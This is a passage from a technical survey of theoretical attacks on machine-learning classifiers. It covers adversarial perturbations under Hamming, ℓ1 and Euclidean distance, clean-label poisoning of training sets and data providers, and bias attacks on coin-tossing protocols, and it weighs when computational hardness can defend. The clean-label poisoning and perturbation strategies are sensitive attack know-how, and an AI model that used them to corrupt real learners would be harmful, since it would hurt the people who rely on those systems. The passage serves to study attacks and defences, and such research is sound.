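For ℓ1 distance, the second space is uniform bits under Hamming distance. The number of ones among N fair coin flips approximately follows a bell curve with mean N/2 and standard deviation √N/2, so a block of N bits can represent one Gaussian coordinate. In 1997, Sergey Bobkov used this connection to derive a theorem about Gaussian space from one about bit strings. Etesami and colleagues turned the connection into a pair of efficient maps.

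With the scaling for variance 1, the maps work as follows:

- **From numbers to bits.** Round N/2 + (√N/2)·xᵢ to the nearest whole number a, then choose a random block of N bits with exactly a ones. Do this for every coordinate. If any number is too extreme to encode, output all zeros.
- **From bits to numbers.** Count the ones in each block, then draw a Gaussian number conditioned on rounding to that count.

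Flipping one bit changes one count by 1, which moves one coordinate by about 2/√N. Rounding can add another 2/√N per coordinate. So w = 2/√N and b = 2n/√N.

There are nN bits in total, so MUCIO needs a constant times √(nN · ln(1/(εδ))) flips. Multiplying by w cancels the N, and the ℓ1 distance is of order

√(n ln(1/(εδ))),

plus the rounding error, which longer blocks make as small as the attacker likes.

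With n = 10,000, ε = δ = 1%, and a million bits per coordinate, T has probability at least about 0.5%, so MUCIO needs to flip at most about 629,000 of the 10 billion bits. Each flip moves a coordinate by 0.002, so the flips move the input by at most about 1,259 in ℓ1, and rounding adds at most 40. For comparison, two random inputs are typically about 11,300 apart in ℓ1.

An unbounded attacker needs 465 in the worst case, which occurs when the sum of the coordinates determines the error region. Because the second space consists of uniform bits, the efficient attacker can replace MUCIO with the later attack that nearly matches Harper's bound, which reduces 1,259 to about 490 before rounding.

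The reduction is only a modest improvement over running MUCIO directly on the Gaussian numbers. All but 0.5% of inputs have every coordinate between −5.03 and 5.03. An attacker can ignore the other inputs, and the members of S with coordinates outside this range, and run MUCIO without the reduction. MUCIO then changes at most 651 coordinates by at most 10.06 each, for a total of at most about 6,550. As n grows, this bound exceeds the reduction's by a factor of only about √(log n).

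Several formulas in the preprint need correcting. The first map divides xᵢ by √n instead of multiplying, so as written every block would have exactly half ones. The second map draws from intervals that cover only half of the number line. The preprint also gives the total rounding error as 1/√n, which is the error for a single coordinate. The total over n coordinates can reach about √n. This does not change the order of the final bound, which is already at least √n.

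A more serious problem is the claim that the statistical distance α is negligible, meaning smaller than 1 over any fixed power of n. The preprint uses n bits per coordinate. Even with correctly centred intervals, this makes α of order 1/√n, or about 0.2% for n = 10,000. If each interval instead began at the value it represents, every coordinate would shift by half an interval, and α would be about 38%. The attack needs α well below both ε and δ, so blocks of n bits can't cover error rates below about 1/√n. Longer blocks solve this, since α is proportional to √n/N for blocks of N bits. A block length polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ is enough, so the theorem still holds for every error rate that MUCIO can handle.

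### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Under Euclidean distance, the existence bound is far smaller and does not depend on n. For a set S of Gaussian probability ε, let S_r be its r-neighbourhood. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Rearrangements and infimum convolutions* (2025) credits to Borell and to Sudakov and Tsirelson, states that

Pr[S_r] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + r),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Half-spaces, the slowest-growing sets, attain equality. If S is the set of points whose first coordinate is below some number a, then expanding S by r just moves the boundary from a to a + r.

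Setting the right-hand side to 1 − δ gives the radius that covers all but a fraction δ of points:

r = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) + Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) ≤ 2 · √(ln(1/(εδ))).

For ε = δ = 1%, the exact radius is 4.65 in every dimension, so an attacker who spreads a perturbation of that size evenly over 10,000 coordinates changes each by less than 0.05.

When S is convex and the attacker has an explicit description of it, the attacker can find the nearest member by standard optimisation. *Discrepancy Theory* (2026) describes an algorithm by Thomas Rothvoss that draws a random Gaussian point and outputs the closest point in the intersection of a convex set K and the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ. The analysis uses the isoperimetric inequality to bound how far the random point is from such sets, even when their probability is exponentially small. In 10,000 dimensions, half of all points lie within 14 of any set of probability e^(−100).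 An attacker with only a membership oracle would have almost no chance of finding such a set by sampling.

For arbitrary sets, it remained open whether an efficient attacker could get close to the isoperimetric bound.

### The first attack under Euclidean distance

Etesami and colleagues obtained a Euclidean attack from the same direct use of MUCIO. Ignoring a small fraction of points leaves only coordinates of size at most a constant times √(log n). If the attacker changes d coordinates, each by at most M, the Euclidean distance is at most M√d. Since d is about √n, this gives

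n^(1/4) · (a power of log n)

when ε and δ are at least 1 over some fixed power of n. For n = 10,000, n^(1/4) is 10, about twice the isoperimetric radius of 4.65. But the constants and logarithms make a large difference. With 651 changes of at most 10.06 each, the bound is about 257, while two independent random inputs are typically only 141 apart. The attacker could do better by drawing fresh points until one landed in S. The bound falls below the typical distance between random inputs only at roughly 160,000 coordinates.

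The reduction through bits does not fix this, because it limits the total number of flips but not how many fall in the same block. An ℓ1 distance of 490 could come from moving 10,000 coordinates by 0.049 each, which is a Euclidean distance of 4.9, or from moving 98 coordinates by 5 each, which is about 49. To approach the isoperimetric bound, an attack has to spread its changes across coordinates whenever the set S allows it.

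### A small push at every moment

The Föllmer process spreads changes in this way. MUCIO reveals one coordinate at a time, while the Föllmer process reveals all of them gradually and together. It builds the input x as the endpoint of a Brownian motion, a random path that accumulates Gaussian noise at a constant rate from time 0 to time 1. A second path receives the same noise plus a small push, called the drift, at every moment, and its endpoint y is a random member of S.

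The drift depends on a continuous version of the partial expectation. At time t, let p be the probability that the second path would end in S if it received only noise from then on. The drift is the gradient of ln p, so it points in the direction that increases p the most proportionally. MUCIO's proof uses the same logarithm.

As *Stability of Talagrand's Gaussian transport-entropy inequality via the Föllmer process* (2019) explains, this drift uses the least energy of any that produces the same distribution of endpoints. (The energy is the average of the squared length of the drift, added up over time.) *Representation formula for the entropy and functional inequalities* (2010) proves that the energy is exactly twice the relative entropy between the endpoint distribution and the Gaussian. As in Marton's coupling, that relative entropy is ln(1/ε). The squared distance between x and y is at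 most the total squared drift, so

average of ‖y − x‖² ≤ 2 ln(1/ε).

This is a case of Talagrand's transport inequality, which differs from his inequality for weighted Hamming distance. For ε = 1% the right-hand side is 9.2, so the average distance is at most 3.03 in any dimension. In the example where the classifier errs on sums of at least 233, the drift raises all coordinates equally and moves the input by about 2.67 on average, compared with a smallest possible average of about 2.33.

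The attacker can estimate the drift with membership queries. It adds random noise for the remaining time, keeps the samples that land in S, and averages their noise. Dividing that average by the remaining time gives the gradient of ln p. A polynomial-time attack would also need a limited number of time steps and enough accuracy in every estimate. The two papers use the process to prove inequalities, which requires neither.

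### A radius that does not grow with the dimension

*New Algorithmic Directions in Optimal Transport and Applications for Product Spaces* resolves the question for Gaussian inputs with an efficient attack whose radius does not depend on n. Classical transport inequalities show that random points can be moved into S with a small average distance. The paper proves an algorithmic version of this result, then uses Markov's inequality to bound the distance for most points.

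Going from a bound on the average to a bound for most points can make it much looser when δ is small. For example, if the average squared distance is 9.2, Markov's inequality guarantees that 90% of points move by less than 9.6 and 99% by less than 30.3, compared with isoperimetric radii of 3.61 and 4.65. But the bound of 30.3 would stay the same for a million coordinates, where the typical length of an input is 1,000, while the older bound grows like n^(1/4).

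When inputs are Gaussian, an efficient attacker can use a perturbation that is tiny relative to the whole input, provided the error rate is large enough for sampling to find errors. A defender therefore cannot count on efficient attacks requiring a few conspicuously large changes, a possibility the Hamming-distance results left open.

### Points on a sphere

The coordinates of a point on a sphere are not independent, because their squares must add up to a fixed number. An attacker can still use the Gaussian attack, since the direction of a Gaussian vector is uniformly random and independent of its length. Given a random point x on the unit sphere, the attacker does the following:

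1. Draw a random length from the distribution of lengths of Gaussian vectors, and multiply x by it. The result is exactly a Gaussian vector.
2. Take as the new target all vectors whose direction lies in S. Their Gaussian probability is exactly ε.
3. Run the Gaussian attack on the new vector.
4. Divide the result by its length to return to the sphere.

Almost all Gaussian vectors have length close to √n, so the last step divides distances by about √n. It could magnify distances near the origin, so Etesami and colleagues restrict the target to vectors of nearly typical length.

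Dividing by √n turns the Gaussian bound of n^(1/4) into n^(−1/4) on the unit sphere, again up to logarithms. The last line of the preprint's proof omits this division, but the theorem includes it. The existence bound is of order n^(−1/2). In 10,000 dimensions, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, while the isoperimetric radius for ε = δ = 1% is about 0.047. With the constants included, the efficient bound is 2.57, which is again useless because the sphere's diameter is only 2.

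With the newer Gaussian attack in step 3, the radius is of order n^(−1/2) for fixed ε and δ, because a distance that does not depend on n is divided by about √n. This applies to Gilmer and colleagues' task of telling two concentric spheres apart. An attacker with only the two oracles can find nearby errors on the inner sphere for any classifier that errs there often enough. The altered point stays on the same sphere, so its true label does not change.

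## Attacks on training data and coin-tossing protocols

A training set of m independent examples is a random point from a product distribution with one coordinate per example, so MUCIO works on any learning task whose examples are drawn independently. The parts of a single example, such as the pixels in a photograph, may depend on each other in any way, which the evasion results do not allow.

### What the attacker can aim for

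Mahloujifar and Mahmoody consider two goals:

- **Failing on a chosen input.** The attacker picks a test input x and wants the trained model to mislabel it. Here ε is the probability, over the random training set, that the learner gets x wrong without an attack.
- **Lowering confidence.** A learner's confidence is the probability that it produces a model with risk below some threshold, such as 5%. The attacker wants a model with higher risk, and ε is 1 minus the confidence.

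Both are cases of a more general theorem about any "bad property" of the finished model that the attacker can test efficiently, such as approving one particular loan application. To test the model's behavior on a chosen input, the attacker runs the model once. Finding a model's exact risk takes too much computation, so the attacker estimates it from fresh labelled examples. Because of this, the theorem only requires the attacked model's risk to reach at least 99% of the threshold, which is 4.95% instead of 5%.

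In this setting ε is a probability over random draws of the training set, not the model's error rate on test inputs. A learner with a 1% error rate might misclassify the same inputs whichever training set it receives, and almost never misclassify any others. The attack on a chosen input matters most when the learner's answer depends on which training set was drawn, as it may for an input near the boundary between two classes.

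### An example with 60,000 training examples

Suppose a learner trains on 60,000 examples, and the bad outcome has probability 1%. MUCIO makes that outcome nearly certain by replacing, on average, at most √(2 × 60,000 × ln 100), or about 743 examples, which is 1.2% of the training set. A budget of 1,487 replacements, or 2.5%, is enough for 99% of training sets. The additive attack's bound for the same task is about 112,800 replacements, nearly twice the size of the training set.

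With 6 million examples and the same ε, the average rises to 7,434 replacements, or only 0.12% of the data. More data does not protect the learner unless it also makes the bad outcome less likely.

Some learners, such as FIND-S from the first section, fail after far fewer changes. FIND-S requires each bit to be 1 until an example with label 1 has a 0 in that position. Suppose the inputs are 100 random bits and the true label is 1 when the first five bits are all 1. Among 1,000 training examples, about 16 have label 1 and a sixth bit of 0. Any one of them makes FIND-S drop the requirement that the sixth bit be 1. If an attacker replaces all of them with other correctly labelled examples, the requirement stays, and the model assigns label 0 to every input whose sixth bit is 0.

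Without an attack, this happens about once in seven million training sets. The general theorem gives an average budget of 178 for an event that rare, about eleven times what the attacker needs here.

### Correct labels, and what the attacker needs

Neither the FIND-S attack nor the general attacks use false labels. Every replacement is a value that the coordinate could have taken, so if the original source labels its examples correctly, the poisoned examples also have correct labels, and checking the labels will not expose them. The attacker influences the learner by choosing which genuine examples it receives.

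Both efficient attacks also work online, so the attacker can tamper with the data as they arrive. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody had earlier proved that small poisoning attacks exist, but their attacker needed the complete training set before changing anything.

In return, the attacker needs a supply of fresh, correctly labelled examples and the ability to run the learning algorithm on any training set. The second requirement takes a lot of computation. With 60,000 examples and ε = 1%, MUCIO reacts to relative changes of about 1.2% in the partial expectation. Estimating a partial expectation of 1% with a relative error one tenth that size takes about 64 million random completions, each of which requires training a model from scratch. The attack runs in polynomial time, but nobody could carry it out in this general form against a large neural network.

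The theorem also assumes a deterministic learner. Suppose a learner uses its own randomness and returns a useless model 1% of the time, whatever the data. Then ε is 1%, but no change to the training set can raise it. An attacker who knows the learner's random seed avoids this problem, because the seed makes the learner's behaviour predictable.

### Why robust statistics still works

Robust statistics is the study of estimators that remain accurate when an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the data. Since 2016, researchers have found such estimators that run in polynomial time on high-dimensional data. An estimator that tolerates 2% corruption might seem incompatible with an attack that needs only 1.2%.

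The two results are compatible because such an estimator almost never fails on clean data, as Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024) proved in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*. Their proof uses concentration of measure in the defender's favour. Suppose a deterministic estimator receives 60,000 examples, and with probability at least 90% the training set is safe, meaning that the estimate stays accurate even if an adversary replaces any 1,200 examples. A clean training set that gives an inaccurate estimate must then differ from every safe set in more than 1,200 examples. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability of drawing such a set is at most about 10⁻¹⁹.

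For an event that rare, MUCIO's average budget is about 2,290 replacements, more than the estimator is guaranteed to tolerate. An attacker with only the two oracles would also need about 10¹⁹ training runs to see the event once.

Robust estimators remain vulnerable to attacks on properties that their guarantees do not cover. For example, an estimated average usually has a probability near 50% of lying above the true one. The attacker can make this almost certain with at most 288 replacements on average, yet the estimate may move only slightly and stay within its guaranteed error. Etesami and colleagues similarly note that robust learning algorithms limit a classifier's overall risk, whereas the attacker may care about a single decision.

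### Attackers who cannot choose which examples to change

Earlier poisoning attacks needed to control a constant fraction of the data. They build on Leslie Valiant's 1985 model of malicious noise, in which the adversary controls each training example independently with probability p. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* traces p-tampering, the version restricted to correct labels, to a 2014 paper on cryptographic security by Austrin and colleagues. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody extended p-tampering in 2017 from single bits to whole training examples.

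Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, gave a polynomial-time attack that raises the probability of a bad outcome from ε to about

ε/(1 − p(1 − ε)).

Suppose ε = 1% and p = 1.24%, so that this attacker controls about as many training examples as MUCIO replaces in the case above. The formula then guarantees only an increase in probability from 1% to 1.012%. To guarantee a probability of 50%, the attacker would have to control 99% of the training set.

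Much of the difference comes from whether the attacker can choose which examples to replace. Suppose one example in 13,000 shows a rare breed of dog, and the learner mislabels a chosen photograph of that breed only if the training set contains no examples of it. A training set of 60,000 contains 4.6 examples of the breed on average, and it contains none about 1% of the time. An attacker who sees every example and can replace any of them needs 4.6 replacements on average. An attacker who controls a random 1.24% of the examples will usually control no examples of the breed, and can raise the failure probability only to about 1.06%.

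The same difference affects whether learning is possible. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") learner must reach any desired accuracy and confidence given enough examples. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody proved that p-tampering cannot prevent this for any constant p below 1, if some available hypothesis fits the truth perfectly. The untouched examples still form a random sample, and all the labels are correct, so a learner that fits the whole training set also fits this random sample.

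PAC learning can become impossible if the attacker sees the examples before choosing up to a fraction p of them to change. When two candidate rules disagree on a region with probability below p, the attacker can remove every example from that region, so the learner cannot tell which rule is true. PAC learning remains possible if the attacker must choose the positions before seeing the examples.

### Corrupting whole data providers

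Training data often come from several organisations, each supplying many examples. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, let an attacker control k of n data providers. A number p between 0 and 1 limits how far each corrupted provider's data may depart from its honest data, with p = 1 meaning full control. Their attack raises the probability of any bad property from ε to

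ε^(1 − pk/n).

If 100 hospitals pool their data and the bad outcome has probability 1%, an attacker who fully controls ten hospitals raises it to about 1.6%, and one who fully controls fifty raises it to 10%. The gain is modest because the attacker chooses which providers to control at the start, but the theorem covers providers that contribute repeatedly and respond to each other's data.

The preliminary version, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), describes the method, a form of rejection sampling. When a corrupted provider is about to contribute, the attacker draws a random continuation of the process and checks whether it ends in the bad outcome. If it does, the attacker submits the first contribution from that continuation. Otherwise, it draws another. Contributions that make the bad outcome more likely therefore appear more often. When the attacker has full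 control, the bound matches one that Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial had proved for coin-tossing protocols with an attacker with unlimited computing power.

### From independent coordinates to random processes

In a coin-tossing protocol, a message may depend on earlier messages, so the messages need not form a product distribution. The attacks still work because their proofs use independence only to ensure that each original value is a fresh random draw given everything so far. This also holds for a random process if its later steps respond to the altered history.

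The budget then limits how many times the attacker intervenes, rather than how many positions differ in the final string. In the earlier example of n copies of a single coin flip, the all-zeros string differs from the only other possible string in all n positions. But if the copies appear one at a time, each repeating the one before, an attacker who changes the first flip from 0 to 1 needs to intervene only once, because the later copies follow.

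For independent coordinates, the number of interventions bounds the Hamming distance between the original point and the final one. A random process has no complete original to compare with, because the later steps that would have occurred without the attack are unknown. The extension does not produce adversarial examples for photographs, because changing one pixel of a finished photograph does not cause the others to be resampled.

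### Ben-Or and Linial's question

Collective coin tossing lets parties who distrust each other agree on a random bit. In the setting that Ben-Or and Linial introduced in 1985, n parties send messages over a public channel, and a fixed rule turns them into a 0 or a 1. An attacker with unlimited computing power can corrupt some parties and send messages on their behalf. Ben-Or and Linial asked how many corrupted parties a protocol can withstand before the attacker controls the result.

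In one simple protocol, each of n parties announces a fair random bit, and the majority value is the result. The number of ones has a standard deviation of √n/2, so an attacker needs on the order of √n corruptions to control the result. With 10,001 parties, an attacker who can replace 50 bits after seeing them raises the probability of a 1 from 50% to about 84%, and 117 replacements raise it to 99%.

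Some protocols withstand the corruption of almost half of the n parties if the attacker must choose whom to corrupt before the protocol starts, as Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020) recount in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*. Most such protocols with several rounds first elect a leader, who then tosses the coin. An adaptive attacker, who chooses whom to corrupt as the protocol runs, can wait for the election and then corrupt the leader. Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no protocol can withstand more than about √n corruptions by an adaptive attacker.

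David Lichtenstein, Linial and Michael Saks proved the conjecture in 1989 for protocols in which each party sends one bit. They also showed that, for fair bits, threshold rules, which output 1 when enough bits are 1, are the most resistant to adaptive attack.

### Who sees the message first

An ordinary adaptive attacker must decide whether to corrupt a party before seeing the message the party is about to send. *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (Goldwasser, Tauman Kalai and Park, 2015) introduced a strong adaptive attacker, who sees the honest messages first and then decides which to replace. The attacks of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody and of Etesami and colleagues are strong adaptive attacks, because the attacker sees each original value before deciding whether to change it.

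A strong attacker sees each party's message before deciding whether to corrupt that party, so it needs fewer corruptions than an ordinary attacker, which must decide beforehand. In the majority protocol, an ordinary attacker trying to make the output 1 uses about half of its corruptions on parties who would have sent a 1 anyway. With 10,001 parties and 117 corruptions, it succeeds with probability 88%, compared with 99% for the strong attacker.

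In some other protocols, an attacker can choose the outcome only if it sees each message before deciding whether to corrupt the sender. In Haitner and Karidi-Heller's example, each of n parties sends 0 with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise, and the result is 1 only if every party sends 1. Without an attack, this happens about 37% of the time. An attacker can force a 0 by corrupting one party. An ordinary attacker who wants a 1 does not know who will send a 0, and even n/2 corruptions raise the probability of a 1 only to about 61%. A strong attacker waits for the zeros and replaces them, which takes one corruption on average. The learner that fails when its training set contains no rare dog has the same structure, with rare dogs in place of zeros.

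Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no one-round protocol can withstand many more than √n strong adaptive corruptions, however long its messages are. They converted the protocol into one with short messages, then into one with single-bit messages, to which they applied the 1989 result. This approach weakens their bound by factors of log n.

Concentration of measure directly gives a sharper bound. In a one-round protocol, the n messages are independent, and a strong attacker sees all of them before changing any. If each outcome has probability 1/2, almost every list of messages is within about √n changes of one that produces the attacker's preferred outcome.

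In 2018, Kalai, Komargodski and Raz proved that an ordinary adaptive attacker can control any protocol in which each party sends one message, of any length, with about √n corruptions. The attacker cannot choose which outcome it forces, as the example with rare zeros shows, and the attack takes exponential time. They also gave a simpler attack for protocols whose messages are fair bits, and there the attacker can choose the outcome. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adapted this attack to long messages by letting the attacker see each message before deciding whether to corrupt it.

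A poisoning attacker must be able to choose the outcome, because pushing a learner toward correct answers would be useless to the attacker. Being able to choose the outcome also matters in attacks on coin tossing, for example when the coin decides whether two companies sign a contract.

### Parties who speak more than once

These attacks assume that each party sends a single message. If 100 parties each speak 10,000 times, the transcript contains a million messages. MUCIO's average budget for an outcome of probability 1/2 is then 1,177 messages, which could come from all 100 parties. Each message might also have too little influence to trigger a rule based on large changes.

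Haitner and Karidi-Heller solved this problem for ordinary adaptive attackers. They proved that √n corruptions, up to powers of log n, are enough to bias any protocol, however many times each party speaks. This settled Ben-Or and Linial's conjecture up to those logarithmic factors.

The attacker calculates how much the next message typically changes the expected outcome, measured by the standard deviation, rather than waiting for a message with a large effect. If the sender is still honest, the attacker corrupts it with a probability that grows with this standard deviation, then makes favourable messages somewhat more likely. The attacked protocol stays statistically close to an honest one, which makes the analysis much simpler.

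As in the 2018 result, the attacker can force one of the two outcomes but cannot always choose which. The failure probability also shrinks only like 1/log log n, which is still about a third for a billion parties. Haitner and Karidi-Heller point out that their approach can be used to study poisoning attacks that corrupt a few sources instead of a few examples, but such an attacker would need to choose the outcome. They announced work in progress showing that a strong adaptive attacker can do so with about √n corruptions.

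The following table compares the attacks.

| Attack | Messages | What the attacker sees before corrupting | Can the attacker choose the outcome? | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks (1989) | one fair bit per party | earlier messages | yes | no |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | one per party, one round | all messages in the round | not in their theorem | no |
| Kalai, Komargodski and Raz (2018), main attack | one per party | earlier messages | no | no |
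| Kalai, Komargodski and Raz (2018), bit attack | one fair bit per party | earlier messages | yes | yes |
| Mahloujifar and Mahmoody; Etesami and colleagues | one per party | earlier messages and the next one | yes | yes |
| Haitner and Karidi-Heller | any number per party | earlier messages | no | not in general |

### Attackers with only a few corruptions

Most of these attacks need at least about √n corruptions. The small-budget attack of Etesami, Gao and colleagues, introduced earlier alongside MUCIO, also works on protocols in which each party sends one message, and it lets the attacker choose the outcome. If that outcome starts at probability 1/2, k replacements raise its probability by at least a constant times k/√n, for any k up to about √n. No attack on the majority protocol can beat this by more than a constant factor, so majority is nearly as resistant as a protocol can be, even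 against a single replacement.

The theorem also applies to poisoning, where each message is a training example or a batch of examples. If a bad outcome has probability 50%, an attacker who can replace ten of 60,000 training examples can raise that probability to at least about 50.7%. If which ten examples the attacker controlled were fixed in advance, the multi-party theorem would guarantee only 50.006%.

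## The premises behind ruling out computational hardness

MUCIO rules out computational hardness as a defence only under certain conditions. The full argument has six premises:

1. The size of an attack is the number of coordinates it changes.
2. Changing about √n of the n coordinates is a small change.
3. The classifier's error rate is at least 1 over some fixed power of n.
4. The attacker can query both the classifier and the ground truth, and can draw fresh inputs.
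5. An attack that runs in polynomial time is feasible.
6. Inputs come from a product distribution.

Therefore, a polynomial-time attack can move almost any input into the error region with a small change, so the attacker's limited computing power does not protect the classifier.

The conclusion follows if all six premises hold. Each fails in some applications, but some failures help the defender more than others.

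### Changing a few pixels a lot, or every pixel a little

Suppose an image consists of n independent brightness values, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the classifier errs exactly when the first pixel is below 0.01. The error rate is 1%, and every image is at most one change away from an error in Hamming distance. In ℓ∞, the distance to an error is the amount by which the first pixel has to fall. Half of all images are at least 0.49 away, and reaching an error from 99% of them takes a radius of 0.98. Adding more pixels does not reduce these distances.

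So no theorem that covers every error region of probability 1% can guarantee an ℓ∞ attack with a useful radius. Garg and colleagues point out that the first polynomial-time attack left the ℓ∞ case open. For the one-pixel error region, even an attacker with unlimited computation can find no error within a small ℓ∞ radius of most images, so the obstacle is not computational.

Other error regions offer no such protection. Suppose the classifier instead errs on the 1% of images with the highest total brightness. With 10,000 pixels, brightening every pixel by about 0.014 puts 99% of images in the error region, and the attacker doesn't need to search. Under ℓ∞, the classifier's robustness depends on the shape of its error region, so its error rate alone is a poor measure of robustness.

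Euclidean distance is more favourable to the attacker. In the one-pixel example the Euclidean distances are also 0.49 and 0.98, but these are small compared with the distance between two random images with 10,000 pixels, which is typically about 41. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses the bound α(r) ≤ exp(−πr²) for the uniform cube. Combined with the general theorem for concentrated spaces, this bound puts 99% of images within about 2.42 of any set of probability 1%, however many pixels there are.

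An efficient attacker can also achieve a radius that does not grow with n. The normal distribution function Φ turns a Gaussian number into a uniform one and shrinks distances by a factor of at least 2.5. The attacker can thus convert the image to Gaussian numbers, run the attack from *New Algorithmic Directions in Optimal Transport and Applications for Product Spaces*, and convert the result back. So for the uniform cube, the conclusion still holds if the first premise uses Euclidean distance instead of Hamming distance, but not if it uses ℓ∞ distance.

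### Whether √n changes are small

A standard image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the pixels were independent, MUCIO's guarantee for a classifier with a 1% error rate would be at most 85 changed pixels on average (11% of the image) and at most 170 (22%) for 99% of images. Each changed pixel can take any brightness that occurs in that position, and a person would notice the changes. For an image with 12 million independent pixels, the average would be at most about 10,500, or less than 0.1% of the image. These changes would be scattered specks, which might still be visible up close.

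Visibility matters less when nobody inspects the input. But √n changes can also be enough to alter the true label. Garg and colleagues mention a stricter definition of success, due to Suggala and colleagues, that requires the classifier to be wrong about the altered input and the true label to stay the same.

The choice of definition can make a large difference. Suppose the input is 10,000 fair bits and the true label is 1 when at least 5,000 of them are 1. The classifier is wrong only on strings with at least 5,117 ones, which it labels 0. Every error has true label 1, so an attacker who starts from a string with true label 0 cannot reach an error without changing the true label. Almost half of all inputs are therefore safe from any attacker under the stricter definition.

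The protection disappears if the classifier makes enough errors on each label. Suppose 1% of random inputs have true label 0 and are misclassified, and another 1% have true label 1 and are misclassified. Given an input x, the attacker looks up its true label and uses only the misclassified inputs with that label as the target set. Each of the two target sets has probability 1%, so MUCIO's guarantee applies to both. If the two labels are equally common, the attack fails with probability at most 2δ on a random input with either label.

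A defender may not need computational hardness against much smaller changes. Lange and colleagues consider Gaussian inputs and classifiers for which at most a fraction Kr of inputs lie within Euclidean distance r of the decision boundary. Their algorithm learns a classifier that is almost as accurate as the best one of this kind, and the fraction of inputs within r of its boundary is at most a constant times Kr. For a flat boundary through the centre, about 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of it. The isoperimetric radius, at which an error rate of 1% becomes 99%, is far larger, at 4.65. At distances between 0.1 and 4.65, a classifier can be robust for most inputs even against an unbounded attacker. But for large modern systems, Lange and colleagues write that training a classifier this robust "remains far from reach".

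### Error rates too low to exploit

The third premise leaves a range of error rates in which computational hardness can help. Suppose the error rate is 2^(−√n). By the existence theorem, most inputs are within about n^(3/4) changes of an error, which is a vanishing fraction of the input. But if the error region is a random set, an attacker with only the two oracles needs about 2^√n queries to find an error.

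Few learners reach error rates that low. A learner trained on m examples usually cannot get its error rate far below 1/m, which satisfies the third premise if m is at most a fixed power of n.

Some learning problems are exceptions because the learner can recover the truth exactly. Suppose an input has 10,000 bits and its true label depends on whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Each labelled example gives one linear equation about the subset, and 10,020 random examples determine the subset with about a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Solving the equations then gives a classifier with no errors. This works only if the labels are correct and the defender knows that the truth is a parity function.

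Testing cannot replace such knowledge. If a classifier makes no mistakes on three million random test inputs, its error rate is below one in a million with 95% confidence. MUCIO's budget is still small at that error rate. The defender needs a proof to rely on a much lower error rate.

### Who can look up the true label

An attack on the error region needs the true label of every artificial input it queries, and MUCIO queries a very large number of them. For 784 fair bits and an error rate of 1%, it responds to relative changes of about 11% in the partial expectation. Estimating a partial expectation of 1% with a relative error one tenth that size takes about 840,000 random completions. If a person labelled one completion per second without a break, that single estimate would take about ten days.

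Some attackers could get the labels much more easily. If the classifier is a fast substitute for a slow but exact program, such as a physical simulation, the attacker can run that program. An attacker could also use a more accurate classifier in place of the ground truth and search for inputs on which the two disagree. However, MUCIO accepts any member of its target set, so it may return an input that only the more accurate classifier gets wrong. The attacker can have a person label the final input and, if necessary, try again with the coordinates in a different order.

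The prediction-change version of the attack does not need the ground truth, because the attacker can query the classifier alone to check whether the label has changed. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that the attacker can also choose the new label. This version does not need the third premise either, because a perfect classifier also gives different labels to different inputs. If a classifier assigns each of two labels to half of all inputs with 10,000 coordinates, changing at most 490 coordinates is enough to alter its answer on 99% of them.

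The drawback is that the new prediction may be correct, because the changes may also have altered the true label. Without the ground truth, the attacker cannot tell whether it is an error.

Whether this matters depends on the definition of success. In Garg and colleagues' security game, the attacker has no oracle for the ground truth and wins if the classifier's answer differs from the original label. On a product distribution, the prediction-change version of MUCIO wins this game against any classifier that gives each label often enough. A defender who objects to the fourth premise therefore has to argue that the true label may have changed, not just that the attacker lacked access to it.

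### What polynomial time means in practice

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's bound on their attack's running time grows as n¹². For 784 coordinates, n¹² is about 5 × 10³⁴. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 1.7 billion years, even without the further factors for ε, δ and the length of each coordinate. The settings in MUCIO's proof are no more practical, since they lead to roughly 4 × 10⁶³ queries with 784 coordinates and ε = δ = 1%.

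Most of this computation comes from the precision that the proofs require. The rougher estimates described above use 840,000 completions each. With two estimates per coordinate, one pass over 784 fair bits would take roughly 1.3 billion queries, or about 22 minutes at a million queries per second. No theorem guarantees that this rougher version works, and it still needs a program that computes the true label.

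A defender therefore cannot treat 5 × 10³⁴ as a security level, because it is an upper bound on the number of steps one attack needs, and a better attack might need far fewer.

The theorem rules out the security cryptographers usually want, in which the attacker's work grows exponentially while the honest user's work grows slowly. Doubling the length of a key squares the work of trying every key, whereas doubling the number of coordinates multiplies n¹² by only 4,096. But the theorem does not rule out weaker protection. If every attack on some classifier needed at least n³ queries, a defender who limited the number of queries might be safe in practice. Neither paper proves such a lower bound or gives an attack that uses few enough queries to exclude one.

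Theoretical guarantees for defenders can be just as impractical. Lange and colleagues' learning algorithm runs in polynomial time for fixed accuracy, but the exponent grows as K² divided by the square of the permitted excess error. For K = 1 and an excess error of 10%, that ratio is 100, before constants and logarithmic factors.

### A task that computational hardness protects

The sixth premise, that the coordinates are independent, is essential. Garg and colleagues proved this by constructing a task with dependent coordinates on which efficient attackers fail, even though the other five premises can all hold.

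Their construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a short signature for any message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check it. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message. The construction starts from an ordinary classification task with a vulnerable classifier h and changes the inputs as follows:

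1. Draw an input x from the original task.
2. Generate a fresh pair of keys and sign x with the secret key.
3. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, which lets a reader recover the key even if an attacker flips a constant fraction of the encoded bits.
4. Output x, the signature and the encoded key as the new input, with the same label as x.

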